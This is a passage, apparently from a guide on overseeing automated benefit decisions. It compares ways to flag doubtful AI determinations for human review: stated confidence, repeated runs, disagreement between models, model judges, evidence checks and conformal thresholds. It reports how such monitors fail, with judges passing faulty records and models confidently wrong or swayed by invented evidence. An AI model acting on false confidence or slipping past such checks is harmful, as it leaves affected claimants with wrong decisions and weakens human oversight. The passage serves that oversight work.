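According to the study, a needless review wastes some of an expert's time, whereas a wrongful exclusion is final. The keyword classifier would have sent 126 more proposals to review, 107 that the committee wanted and only 19 that it didn't, so an agency would have to value its reviewers' time very highly to prefer the language model here.

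This is much stronger evidence of a difference than Seck's benchmark offers, but it doesn't establish that keywords are better than language models in general. The study doesn't name the model. The language-model method also used fixed rules to exclude any proposal containing certain out-of-scope phrases, and these rules may have caused some of the 175 wrongful exclusions. The keyword lists might have had an advantage too, since the study describes no separate set of proposals for developing them. A fairer rerun would use a current, named model, remove the exclusion rules, and have each method rank new proposals and pass on its top 370.

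## Choosing signals that show when a decision is doubtful

The hypothetical agency can review 1,500 of its 10,000 monthly cases, and it must choose them before the determinations take effect. To choose them, it needs a *confidence signal*, any measurement that helps estimate how likely a determination is to be wrong. The signal may be a percentage from a language model, a comparison between two models or a simple test for a missing document. All signals miss some kinds of error. Some need almost no extra computation, while others take dozens of extra model runs per case.

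### Calibration and ranking

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. If a system is well calibrated, about 90% of the decisions it gives a confidence of 90% will be right. The usual measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). An evaluator sorts the decisions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and takes a weighted average of the gaps:

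ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − mean confidence_b|

N is the number of decisions and n_b is the number in bin b. A perfectly calibrated signal scores 0.

Someone choosing cases for review instead needs wrong decisions to get lower confidence than right ones. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, of one right and one wrong decision drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often you would win, counting a tie as half a win. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 means every right decision has higher confidence than every wrong one.

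Here are two possible signals for the agency's 10,000 cases, 600 of them wrong:

| | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|
| **Confidence** | 94% for every case | 99% for 8,500 cases, 90% for 1,500 |
| **Errors** | 600 of 10,000 | 150 of the 8,500, 450 of the 1,500 |
| **ECE** | 0 | 0.85 × 0.008 + 0.15 × 0.20 ≈ 0.04 |
| **AUROC** | 0.5 | 0.67 + 0.31/2 ≈ 0.82 |

For signal B, the bet wins outright if the right decision is in the 99% group and the wrong one is in the 90% group, which happens in 8,350/9,400 × 450/600 = 67% of draws. Another 31% are ties.

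Signal A is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing cases, because every case has the same score. Signal B overstates accuracy on the 1,500 cases, only 70% of which are right, but reviewing them would expose 450 of the 600 errors.

Calibration and discrimination also vary separately in real models. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that rescaling GPT-4.1's probabilities cut its ECE from 0.442 to 0.157, while its AUROC stayed between 0.62 and 0.64. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), Microsoft-Decision-1 was badly overconfident, with an ECE of 0.331, but had a respectable AUROC of 0.811. Overconfidence is easier to fix than a low AUROC. An operator with enough reference decisions can learn that decisions scored 95% are right only 70% of the time and relabel the score, but relabelling can't separate a right decision from a wrong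 one with the same score.

Calibration still matters if the agency wants to add up the scores to estimate how many errors remain. But ECE depends on the choice of bins. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) reports an ECE of 0.079 with five bins and 0.211 with ten for the same 257 forecasts. AUROC needs a reasonable number of errors. The rheumatology study gives no AUROC for GPT-6 Sol on one set of exam questions because the model got so few wrong.

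### The model's own confidence

The easiest signal to get is a confidence percentage that the model states with its answer, but this percentage is often close to 100%. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Many larger models do better, but not all. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports an expected calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) of 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.344 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so an agency has to test the model it uses.

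A language model writes in small units called tokens. Before it chooses each token, it calculates *token probabilities*, one for each possible option. If the determination is a single word such as "grant", the operator can read off that word's probability. This requires no extra text from the model, as *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) points out, but the supplier has to make the probabilities available.

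The same method can make stated confidence less coarse. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) looks at the first decimal digit of the model's confidence and uses the probability of all ten digits it might have written:

c = Σ P(d) × (d/10 + 0.05)

Suppose the model would write 0.9 with a probability of 60% and 0.7 with a probability of 40%. Its confidence becomes 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.87. Two cases that would both have received 0.9 can now have different scores, which lets the agency rank them.

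Neither stated confidence nor token probabilities are clearly better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) found an AUROC of 0.74 for the first and 0.76 for the second in Gemma, Google's open model. When asked to verify its answers, Gemma confirmed 98% of the right ones but also 68% of the wrong ones. At those rates, self-checking would flag about 380 of the agency's cases, roughly half of them wrong, and leave 408 silent errors.

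Newer models can rank their answers fairly well by how likely they are to be correct. On the RheumBench benchmark, the probability that GPT-6 Sol gave its chosen answer had an AUROC of 0.872, though the 95% interval ran from 0.75 to 0.96.

Even with better models, the main weakness remains that the confidence score is based on the same file as the decision. If a travel record shows a parent leaving the country but not returning, a model can be justifiably confident that the file supports stopping Child Benefit. For the family that came home by ferry, that decision would be wrong despite its high confidence score.

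### Agreement across repeated runs

An operator can also run the same case several times and measure how often the most common answer appears. If 8 runs out of 10 end in "deny", the agreement is 80%. Ten runs take about ten times as much computation as one. The method is useless for fixed rules, which give the same answer every time.

Agreement between repeated runs can also mislead with language models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed results from 53 participants in a graduate computer science course, who ran models 50 times per question on graduate-level science questions with four options. In 77% of the GPT-4.1 results, at least 80% of the runs gave the same answer, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those results. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini gave less consistent answers but was about as accurate.

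GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, but a smaller check on Claude models had a similar result. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of 48 questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less consistent, but 20% of its answers that reached 80% agreement were wrong, so a model that repeats itself more isn't necessarily right more often. Routine eligibility cases should produce far fewer errors than these questions, a few of which may also have faulty answer keys.

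Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content in only 56% of cases. An agency that uses repeated runs should therefore vary the order of the options, and perhaps of the documents, so that it doesn't mistake a tendency to pick the second option for confidence. It can also save money by stopping once the answers converge. In Ding's simulation, this used 60% fewer runs with no increase in errors.

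Ding also compared three signals on the same 50 science questions, using GPT-4.1-mini. The rank correlation with being right was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence, and 0.19 for the probability the model gave to "True" when asked about its own answer. The uncertainty was too great to tell which signal was best.

### Agreement between models

If repeated runs of one model tend to make the same mistakes, a second model might be a better check. The agency would flag every case on which the two models disagree, which takes one more run per case. This check misses errors when both models make the same mistake, so it works less well the more often that happens.

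Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this. If the models' error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

share of cases both get wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁)] × √[p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose both models get 6% of the agency's cases wrong, and every determination is either grant or deny. If their errors were independent, both models would be wrong on 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.36% of cases, or 36 a month. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong on about 205 a month. These cases aren't flagged, because two models that are both wrong about a case must give the same answer.

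Disagreement would still be a useful signal in this example. It would flag 790 cases, including 395 of the first model's 600 errors, whereas reviewing 790 cases chosen at random would find about 47. But there would be nearly six times as many silent errors as there would be if the models' errors were independent.

A correlation of 0.3 is realistic. Gorbett and colleagues asked 15 open-weight models to judge whether claims were true, and the errors in their text answers had an average correlation of 0.25. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

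Choosing models from different families helped little. Gorbett and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing across families reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. This is because, under the formula, a less accurate second model can cancel the benefit of less correlated errors. An agency should therefore care more about the second model's accuracy than about who made it.

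Adding more models brings quickly diminishing returns. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

When all nine voters agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent voters of the same accuracy would have been right almost every time they agreed. Unanimity was clearly much weaker evidence of a correct answer than it looked, though some of the errors are arguable because Kohli deliberately included sentences on which human annotators disagree.

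Legal questions are closer to an agency's work. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed the same 17 problems. That is 5.2% of the total, more than twice the share predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. However, a problem that every model fails may have a wrong answer key, and models that fail may still give different answers,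 so the result is better evidence that models find the same problems difficult than that they agree on the same wrong answers.

### Fixed rules and model judges

A fixed rule check compares a determination with a condition written in advance, such as "no refusal for missing documents while an upload is unprocessed". Running it takes almost no computation, but staff have to write it and keep it up to date, and it misses anything they didn't think of. A *model judge* is a second language model that checks the first one's work for mistakes. It can detect mistakes that no rule covers, but it needs at least one more model run, often a long one.

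Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, compared the two by introducing faults on purpose. Ghafouri started with 193 correct records of an AI agent working in a simulated hospital records system, and made 416 copies with one fault in each. A rule checker and six open-weight model judges then looked for the faults. These are the percentages they caught:

| Fault | Rule checker | Majority of judges |
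|---|---|---|
| **Required laboratory check skipped** | 100% | 95% |
| **Laboratory result ignored** | 100% | 85% |
| **Wrong unit** | 30% | 100% |
| **Wrong clinical code** | 0% | 100% |
| **Value misreported** | 70% | 35% |
| **All 416 faults, including other kinds** | 71% | 87% |

Together they caught 97%, about what one would expect if they missed faults independently, since 29% × 13% is roughly 4%. Adding five more judges to the best one helped much less than adding a cheap check of a different kind. Ghafouri mainly measured how much more often a judge flagged a faulty record than its correct original. The difference was 81 percentage points for the best single judge and about 85 for all six together.

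The judges' accuracy depended heavily on what they could read. When they had only the agent's final answer, they could not tell faulty records from correct ones, and they flagged 56% of the correct ones. Giving them the agent's actions and the hospital system's responses cut this false alarm rate to 7%. Adding the agent's reasoning didn't help overall, and it reduced detection of misreported values by 18 percentage points. An agency should therefore give a judge the original documents and leave out the first model's explanation.

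Some judges found a fault and still passed the case. Ghafouri read 40 explanations for "safe" verdicts and found nine that mentioned a contradiction with the record. An agency could reduce this risk by asking the judge to list contradictions and having ordinary software flag any case where the list isn't empty.

The 97% is probably too optimistic for live use. The correct records had to pass the rule checker to enter the study, so the experiment can't show how often the rules would flag correct records. A larger share of the judges' warnings would also be false where faults are rare. If 1% of records were faulty, only a quarter of the best judge's warnings would be right, compared with 63% if 5% were faulty.

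### Is the evidence there, and does it agree?

Many wrong decisions begin with a document that never arrived or two records that contradict each other. An evidence check tests for these problems directly, without using the model's confidence. For example, HMRC's payroll check compared travel matches with an independent source.

Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested such checks on language models in *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*. They wrote 40 healthcare scenarios, such as a request for a repeat prescription, and produced 400 synthetic episodes from them. Each scenario had a clean version and four altered ones, with a missing fact, an outdated summary, a contradiction or a warning sign that arrived late. The model had to answer, ask for clarification, decline or escalate to a person.

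Five small open models, with 1.7 to 9.7 billion parameters, were tested on 320 episodes, 100 of which required escalation. The models were instructed to look for missing and conflicting information and told that a missed escalation was worse than a needless one, but they still missed between 32% and 97% of the required escalations. For one model, Gemma-3-4B, these instructions raised the miss rate from 36% to 48%, because it asked for clarification when it should have escalated.

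The models' stated confidence was little help. The largest model had a fairly good ECE of 0.10 but an AUROC of only 0.67. The best rule Zheng and colleagues found using confidence alone didn't change any decisions.

They then built a score from confidence and three simple text searches:

R = w_u × (1 − confidence) + w_c × C + w_m × M + w_h × H

C, M and H are each 1 if the text contains a phrase suggesting conflicting information, missing information or high risk, respectively, and 0 otherwise. The weights w set how much each part counts. A case with a high enough score went to a person, whatever the model had chosen. This cut missed escalations to between 12% and 24%, while 7% to 17% of the episodes that needed no escalation were escalated anyway. Leaving confidence out of the score worked just as well for four of the models and better for the fifth.

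But the searches depended on exact wording. Zheng and colleagues wrote ten phrases that each search should find. The searches found all of these phrases but none of their paraphrases. For example, "shortness of breath" raised a flag, but the medical term "dyspnea" did not. One search also mistook "pharmacy, lot number" for a mention of a numb arm, because the words contain "arm" and "numb". A language model that compares meanings found 90% of the high-risk paraphrases but only 30% of those about missing information.

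A benefits agency can avoid part of this problem by checking data fields instead of prose. The document service can record whether a lookup succeeded, failed or found nothing, and a rule can flag every refusal that follows a failed lookup. Contradictions inside letters are harder to detect, and the agency would need to test its detector on wording that the people who built it have never seen.

The improvement may not carry over to real clinics. One author set all the correct answers, and no clinician checked them. The people who wrote the searches also knew the scenarios. Zheng and colleagues did not test any frontier models, but the closest evidence on larger models suggests the problem persists in some form. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that eight models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-397B, were miscalibrated and inconsistent about when to escalate.

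*BABA-Bench* (2026) tested 14 models as advocates for patients in 47 simulated cases based on real ones. Claude Opus 5 reached the required outcome in 81.6% of runs, but it also met the rules on evidence, permissions and prohibited actions in only 52.5% of all runs. Checking the outcome alone would therefore have passed work that broke the rules in about 29% of runs. When the models received a verified procedure to follow, two met every requirement in more than 90% of runs.

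Another consistency check is to ask a model opposite questions in separate runs, such as whether the applicant's income is above the limit and whether it is below. If the model answers yes to both, the agency knows that at least one answer is wrong, even without a reference decision. Gorbett and colleagues used such pairs to detect errors that two models shared. Contradictions in the models' text answers exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors, depending on the test. The rest were consistent mistakes, in which both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one.

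### Irrelevant and invented evidence

A check that only counts documents will pass a file full of irrelevant ones. Such documents can also make a model more likely to decide. Aggarwal asked 12 frontier models questions that nobody could reliably answer, such as whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days. The models could give a probability, search the web or decline. They answered 6.5% of the time when they had only the question, and 54.0% of the time when they also had a panel of market indicators. The average distance of their stated probabilities from 50% rose only slightly, from 4.7 to 7.7 percentage points.

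The panel had almost the same effect when its figures were invented. In a second experiment, the models answered 24.5% of the time with a short panel of real figures and 37.6% of the time with a longer one. When Aggarwal invented every number on the longer panel, the models answered 36.8% of the time.

These figures need some caution because an answer of "52%" counted as a commitment, although it is close to even odds. Counting only probabilities at least 15 points from 50% would have reduced the 54.0% to 7.5%. The longer panel also had most of its effect on three Claude models. Claude Sonnet 5's rate rose from 4% to 63% with real figures, and to 71% when most of the indicators were invented. Four of the other models never answered, and three almost always did.

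An agency should test what its system does as well as the confidence it reports. For example, it can add an official-looking but irrelevant letter to a file that should go to a person, and see whether the system now decides the case. Aggarwal also found that asking the models to judge first whether the question was answerable reduced commitment from 54.0% to 10.2%. An instruction of the same length to be thorough reduced it only to 47.6%.

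### Past corrections as a signal

An agency can also use its reviewers' corrections as a signal, because they show which kinds of case tend to go wrong. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication* (Oni, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to cancer records. Researchers divide a patient's cancer treatment into numbered "lines", and someone must decide whether each change of drugs starts a new one. GPT-5-mini made 780 of these decisions for 136 patients, whose cases clinicians had already decided.

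Its 56 errors were concentrated in a few kinds of change. Switches to a different class of drug made up 63% of the changes but only 5% of the errors. Changes involving a transplant made up 9% of the changes and 34% of the errors.

The method groups similar changes and starts from how consistently clinicians decided them. If they reviewed n changes of one kind and counted a of them as new lines, the estimated share of new lines is

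r = (a + 1) / (n + 2)

If the model calls a change a new line, the first estimate of its chance of being wrong is π = 1 − r. If it doesn't, π = r. The method then updates this with the model's own record. If clinicians overturned e of the last m calls of the same type, the chance of error is

p = (e + 4π) / (m + 4)

Suppose clinicians reviewed ten changes of one kind and counted nine as new lines. Then r = 10/12 = 0.83. If a model calls the next such change a new line, the first estimate of the chance that it is wrong is π = 1 − r = 0.17. If clinicians overturned one of the model's eight earlier calls of this type, the updated estimate is p = (1 + 4π)/(8 + 4) = 0.14. The 4 sets how much weight the first estimate keeps as reviews accumulate. A patient's overall confidence is the product of 1 − p for all of that patient's changes. Clinicians review the patients with the lowest confidence first.

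Oni and colleagues simulated how many patients clinicians would have to review before no more than 5% of the whole group had an uncorrected error:

| How the method chooses patients | Share reviewed |
|---|---|
| At random | 81.9% |
| Lowest stated confidence of the model | 62.2% |
| Past corrections | 44.6% |
| Perfect knowledge of the errors | 29.8% |

The model's stated confidence did worse because 96% of its scores were 8 or higher out of 10. A patient's score therefore depended mostly on how many treatments the patient had received. The method based on corrections was much better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.058 against 0.278, so its scores gave a usable estimate of how many errors remained.

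This signal needs no extra model runs, and Oni and colleagues note that it can also score rule-based systems. At HMRC, it might have lowered confidence in matches with journeys out of Belfast after the first few enquiries found eligible families. The evidence so far comes from a simulation on one group of only 136 patients. The simulated groups of 100 were all drawn from those patients, so their close agreement is weak evidence that the results would hold at other hospitals.

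The signal also reflects the reviewers' mistakes. Australian officials assumed that automatic cancellation was lawful, so they would have confirmed the unlawful cancellations, and each confirmation would have raised the system's confidence in the next one. When a new kind of error first appears, there are no past reviews of it to base the signal on.

### Combining signals

Cognitive Core, the system that Seck tested on insurance appeals, combines several of these signals in three layers. The first layer consists of *mechanical signals*, which ordinary software calculates. After a retrieval step, for example, the software divides the number of sources that returned data by the number the step was supposed to consult. After a verification step, it divides the number of rules checked by the number that apply. For several other steps, it measures how often the output cites evidence.

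The second layer contains the model's own judgements, which count for 40% of the score. The model rates the quality of its reasoning separately from how clearly the evidence supports the conclusion, because a case with little evidence should remain in doubt even when the reasoning is sound. The third layer checks all the steps together for contradictions and other problems that no single step would reveal. If it finds a critical problem, it marks the conclusion as unwarranted, however high the score.

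The override is probably the best part of the design, because in an ordinary average a model's high confidence could outweigh a serious contradiction. If the mechanical signals make up 60% of the score and the model's ratings 40%, a case that scores 0.5 on the signals and 0.95 on the ratings would get 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.68, which might look acceptable.

Seck's argument that a model can't inflate the mechanical signals by overrating itself holds for the count of sources, but a model can raise its citation rate by citing more, whether or not the citations support the conclusion. A source can also return data that don't settle the question. Seck's 11 appeals don't show how much each layer contributes, because the benchmark includes no runs with a layer removed.

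More elaborate combinations can do worse than a single signal. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) reported an AUROC of 0.851 for GPT-5.5 on its own and 0.783 when its output went through a pipeline that combined several sources of uncertainty. The sample had only 200 cases and the intervals overlapped, so the pipeline may not have lowered performance, but there was no sign that it helped.

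The agency can test a new signal on the cases it has already spot-checked. In its sample of 500 unflagged cases, 9 were decided wrongly and 491 correctly. If a check for failed document lookups would have flagged 4 of the 9 errors and 20 of the correct decisions, the agency can estimate its monthly effect. Each sampled case represents 17 unflagged cases, so the check would cut silent errors from about 153 a month to 85 and add about 408 reviews. Four errors are too few to rely on, so the agency should repeat the test on several months of samples before it adopts the check.

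## Deciding which cases a person must review

The hypothetical agency can use a confidence signal to rank its cases from most to least doubtful. To decide where in the ranking to stop reviewing, it also has to compare the cost of a review with the harm the review is likely to prevent.

### The cost rule

A review prevents harm only if the determination is wrong and the reviewer corrects it. Let p be the probability that the determination is wrong, k the catch rate, H the harm done by a wrong determination and C the cost of a review. The review is worth doing when

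p × k × H > C, or p > C / (k × H)

If a review costs $20, an error does $1,000 of harm and reviewers catch 80% of errors, a review is worth its cost when the chance of error is above 20 / (0.8 × 1,000) = 2.5%. The agency should therefore review a decision even if it is 97% likely to be right. If reviewers caught only 40% of errors, each review would prevent half as much harm and the threshold would double to 5%.

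About 30% of the agency's 1,500 flagged determinations are wrong, so each $20 review prevents an average of $240 of harm. The 8,500 unflagged cases have an error rate of about 1.8%, which is below the threshold. But they may include a group that is worth reviewing. In the earlier example of a stratified sample, reviewers found errors in 4.0% of unflagged refusals and stopped payments, and in 1.6% of unflagged approvals:

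| | Refusals and stopped payments | Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| **Unflagged cases** | 1,000 | 7,500 |
| **Cost of reviewing them all** | $20,000 | $150,000 |
| **Errors corrected** | 32 | 96 |
| **Harm prevented at $1,000 an error** | $32,000 | $96,000 |

On these figures, the agency should review every refusal but not every approval. The sample leaves some doubt, because the true error rate for refusals could be as low as 2.2%. But a wrongly stopped benefit probably does more than $1,000 of harm. If the harm were $5,000, the threshold would be 0.5%, and the refusals would clearly be worth reviewing.

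The simple rule ignores reviewers who change a sound determination to a wrong one. If they do this in 2% of sound cases, and each mistake also does $1,000 of harm, the condition becomes

p × 0.8 × 1,000 − (1 − p) × 0.02 × 1,000 > 20

and the threshold rises from 2.5% to 4.9%. At $1,000 an error, reviewing all the refusals would then do more harm than good. An agency should measure both kinds of reviewer error before it relies on a threshold this low.

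Staff time may run out before the agency reaches the threshold. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* therefore adds a limit on the share of cases that people can review. Within that limit, the agency should start with the cases where review prevents the most harm for the time it takes. These aren't always the most doubtful cases. For example, a refusal with a 4% chance of error and $5,000 at stake is worth $160 to review, while an approval with a 15% chance of error and $1,000 at stake is worth $120.

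### When the probabilities are wrong

The cost rule fails when the system is overconfident. Suppose the system estimates a 1% chance of error for each of 2,000 cases, but 6% of them are wrong. The agency would expect each review to prevent $8 of harm and would skip the reviews, when each would actually prevent $48 on average. Skipping them would save $40,000 but let through 96 errors that reviewers would have corrected, causing $96,000 of harm.

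Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, studies a similar rule for a small language model that can hand a task to a stronger model partway through. By the end of its answer, the small model should hand over if its chance of being right is below

q − γ/L

where q is the stronger model's chance of being right, γ is the cost of handing over and L is the cost of a wrong answer. In Shaikh's simulation these were 0.9, 0.15 and 1, which gives a threshold of 75%.

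Shaikh then gave some wrong answers the same confidence signals as right ones. Doing this to 30% of the wrong answers reduced accuracy from 95.2% to 85.7%. The small model also handed over fewer tasks, 37% instead of 47%, because it kept the errors that looked safe. A manager who saw only the shorter review queue might think the system had improved.

The simulation shows how the rule fails but doesn't measure how often real models are confidently wrong. Shaikh also tested two small Qwen models on 257 programming tasks, using a fixed threshold. The smaller model failed 97 tasks and the larger one failed 43 of those, so handing exactly those 97 tasks to the larger model would still have left 43 errors. Flagged cases can be harder for human reviewers too, so the agency should measure k on flagged cases rather than ordinary files.

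Shaikh proves that, at a threshold set by costs, the extra cost per case is at most L times the average error in the probability. An average error of 5 percentage points could therefore cost the agency up to $50 a case, more than the price of a review. Shaikh concludes that improving the probabilities matters more than refining the threshold.

Spot checks can correct some of a system's overconfidence. If they show that 6% of the cases the system gave a 1% chance of error were decided wrongly, the agency can change that score to 6% and have a person review those cases.

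### Conformal risk control

The agency can also set its threshold without trusting the probabilities. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, describe a method that uses cases whose right answers are already known. It needs only a risk score that puts doubtful cases above safer ones. The agency could apply it like this:

1. Choose a limit, such as silent errors in no more than 1% of all cases.
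2. Draw 2,000 recent cases at random, both flagged and unflagged, and obtain reference decisions for them. This is the calibration set. It must not include cases that anyone used to build or tune the score.
3. For each possible threshold, count the wrong determinations that would have taken effect without review. Call this number W.
4. Choose the highest threshold at which (W + 1) / (n + 1) is within the limit, where n is the size of the calibration set. With 2,000 cases, W can be at most 19, because 20/2,001 is just under 1%.
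5. Send every new case with a score above the threshold to a person.

The added 1 stands for the next case, which the method counts as an error because nobody knows its right answer yet. Suppose the agency did know the answer and set the threshold so that at most 1% of all 2,001 cases were silent errors. If the new case is like the others, it is equally likely to be any of the 2,001, so its chance of being a silent error is at most 1%. Counting it as an error can only make the threshold stricter, and a stricter threshold never adds a silent error.

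A 1% limit needs at least 99 calibration cases. With fewer, the formula gives more than 1% even if W is zero, and the agency would have to review every case.

The limit holds on average across calibration sets, so any one set may give a threshold that is slightly too loose. With 2,000 cases and a 1% limit, the true rate would typically differ from 1% by about 0.2 percentage points. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on medical images with a limit of 10%. Over 1,000 trials, the average loss was 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual trials exceeded the limit.

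Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CRC-Router*, applied the method to software that looks for 14 conditions in chest X-rays. For each condition, they wanted unreviewed errors on at most 5% of all X-rays. The software met this limit for 13 conditions and exceeded it for collapsed lung, at 5.9%. On average, unreviewed errors fell from 9.2% to 3.9%, and the software still decided 91.3% of cases alone. Four conditions would have met the limit without any review.

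The method did worse when Li and colleagues attached it to MedRAX, an AI agent for reading X-rays, and used the agent's own image model. The average error rate was 4.8%, but only 7 of the 14 conditions met the 5% limit, and one reached 7.0%. An operator should therefore check that the error rate stays within the limit on new cases after setting the threshold. Software could also miss every patient with a condition that affects 3% of people and still meet a 5% limit on its overall error rate, so missed conditions need a separate limit.

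### Limiting errors among unreviewed cases

The 1% limit above applies to all the agency's cases. If the agency had to review 60% of them to meet the limit, the error rate among the unreviewed 40% could be as high as 2.5%.

The basic method can't limit the error rate among unreviewed cases, because a stricter threshold can raise it. Suppose 10 of 1,000 unreviewed determinations are wrong, and the agency flags 100 of the correct ones for review. The number of silent errors stays at 10, but the rate rises from 1.0% to 1.1%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the guarantee can fail badly for measures that can rise as the threshold gets stricter.

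Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, provides a correction. The agency picks the loosest threshold at which the error rate among unreviewed calibration cases is no more than a target α. For targets below 50%, the guaranteed limit is then α plus a margin of

2 × (1 − α) × K / (n + 1)

K measures how unstable the threshold is. To calculate it, the agency leaves out one case at a time and records the largest number of places the threshold moves in the ranking. It repeats this on many resampled calibration sets and averages the results. With 2,000 cases and a K of 5, the margin is about 0.5 percentage points, so an agency that wants to promise 2% should aim for 1.5%.

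Another method, Learn-Then-Test, treats each possible threshold as a hypothesis and keeps those that pass a statistical test. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026) uses it to limit the error rate among automatically approved data from financial documents, calculating separately for each type of field. A benefits agency could likewise calibrate refusals and approvals separately, so that a low error rate for approvals doesn't hide a high one for refusals. Each group would need its own reference decisions.

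All these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the calibration set. A threshold calibrated on HMRC's Child Benefit pilot, for example, would have had no guarantee in the rollout, because the rollout looked back five years instead of one. A change in the law also breaks the assumption, because the old reference decisions may no longer be right.

*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) points out that the basic method assumes fixed calibration data and doesn't model the review workload. The agency therefore has to keep adding recent cases to that data and check that its staff can review everything above the threshold. If they can't, it needs more reviewers or a better signal, because raising the threshold would mean abandoning the limit.

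### Reviews that don't depend on confidence

Some cases should go to a person whatever their score. If an error would do $20,000 of harm, the cost rule sets the threshold for review at a 0.125% risk of error. By the rule of three, the agency would need about 2,400 similar cases without an error to show that the risk was below that. Few agencies have that many reference decisions for one kind of case, so it makes sense to review every case of that kind. *Mandatory review* means that such a determination can't take effect until a person has approved it.

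The agency can define these cases by conditions that ordinary software can check:

| Reason for review | Possible condition | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Type of decision** | The determination refuses, cuts or stops a benefit | The system records enrolment in a limited programme as an approval |
| **Missing evidence** | A required lookup failed or has not finished | A failed lookup returns an empty result that looks normal |
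| **Vulnerable person** | The file shows a disability, a serious illness or a young child | The file lacks this information |
| **New rule** | The law, the software or a data source has changed recently | Nobody tells the operator about the change |
| **Irreversible effect** | The person could lose a home or miss urgent treatment | The agency doesn't know enough about the person's circumstances |

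These conditions can catch errors the software makes with high confidence, but each depends on the software receiving the right information. If Michigan's system failed to identify Marie Noon as disabled, a rule requiring review only for people marked as disabled would not have sent her case to a reviewer, but a rule covering every Medicaid refusal would have.

Missing evidence alone could fill the review queue. In the simulated credit pipeline of *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, 15.6% of cases lacked a response from at least one necessary source. At the hypothetical agency, the same rate would produce 1,560 such cases a month, slightly more than its reviewers can handle. The software should therefore retry a failed lookup before it sends the case to a person.

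A new rule needs extra review only until the agency has evidence that it works. The agency could review the first 300 determinations under the rule and reduce review if none is wrong, which would suggest an error rate below 1%. But the reviewers must know the new law, or they will approve decisions that break it.

When a decision's effects are irreversible, a delay may help more than a review. HMRC now gives families a month to reply, during which a parent can point out a cancelled flight that no reviewer could find in the file.

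### Enforced conditions and optional overrides

Mandatory review works only if the software stops a decision from taking effect until an authorised person has approved it. With an optional override, the decision takes effect unless somebody intervenes. In Seck's Cognitive Core, the "gate" tier requires prior approval, but the "spot check" tier does not.

Requiring a person's approval before a decision takes effect matters most when staff are busy, because with only an optional override, wrong determinations take effect if nobody opens them in time. Making decisions wait for approval can also do harm, so the agency has to decide what happens in the meantime. It can keep paying an existing benefit until someone approves the decision to stop it. A new applicant has no payment to continue, so the agency may need to set a deadline for the review or make a provisional payment.

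The block belongs at the execution step, where it covers every route to the same result. In Australia, this block would also have stopped the 45 cancellations that the system made under a different section of the law after the pause. An operator can test it by submitting an unapproved dummy case and checking that the system doesn't act on it.

Reviewers need useful evidence as well as an approval button. At HMRC, for example, software could have blocked each Child Benefit suspension until someone had entered the result of the payroll check. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* recommends specifying what evidence reviewers receive, what competence they need and when they must escalate. It also recommends letting them abstain when they can't tell whether a decision is right.

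### Requiring a person only for refusals

Some rules require human review only when the decision goes against the person. Such a rule applies in WISeR, a trial in Original Medicare, the part of Medicare that the US government runs itself. Private companies in the trial use AI and clinicians to assess requests for certain treatments in six states. The trial began in January 2026 and is due to run until the end of 2031.

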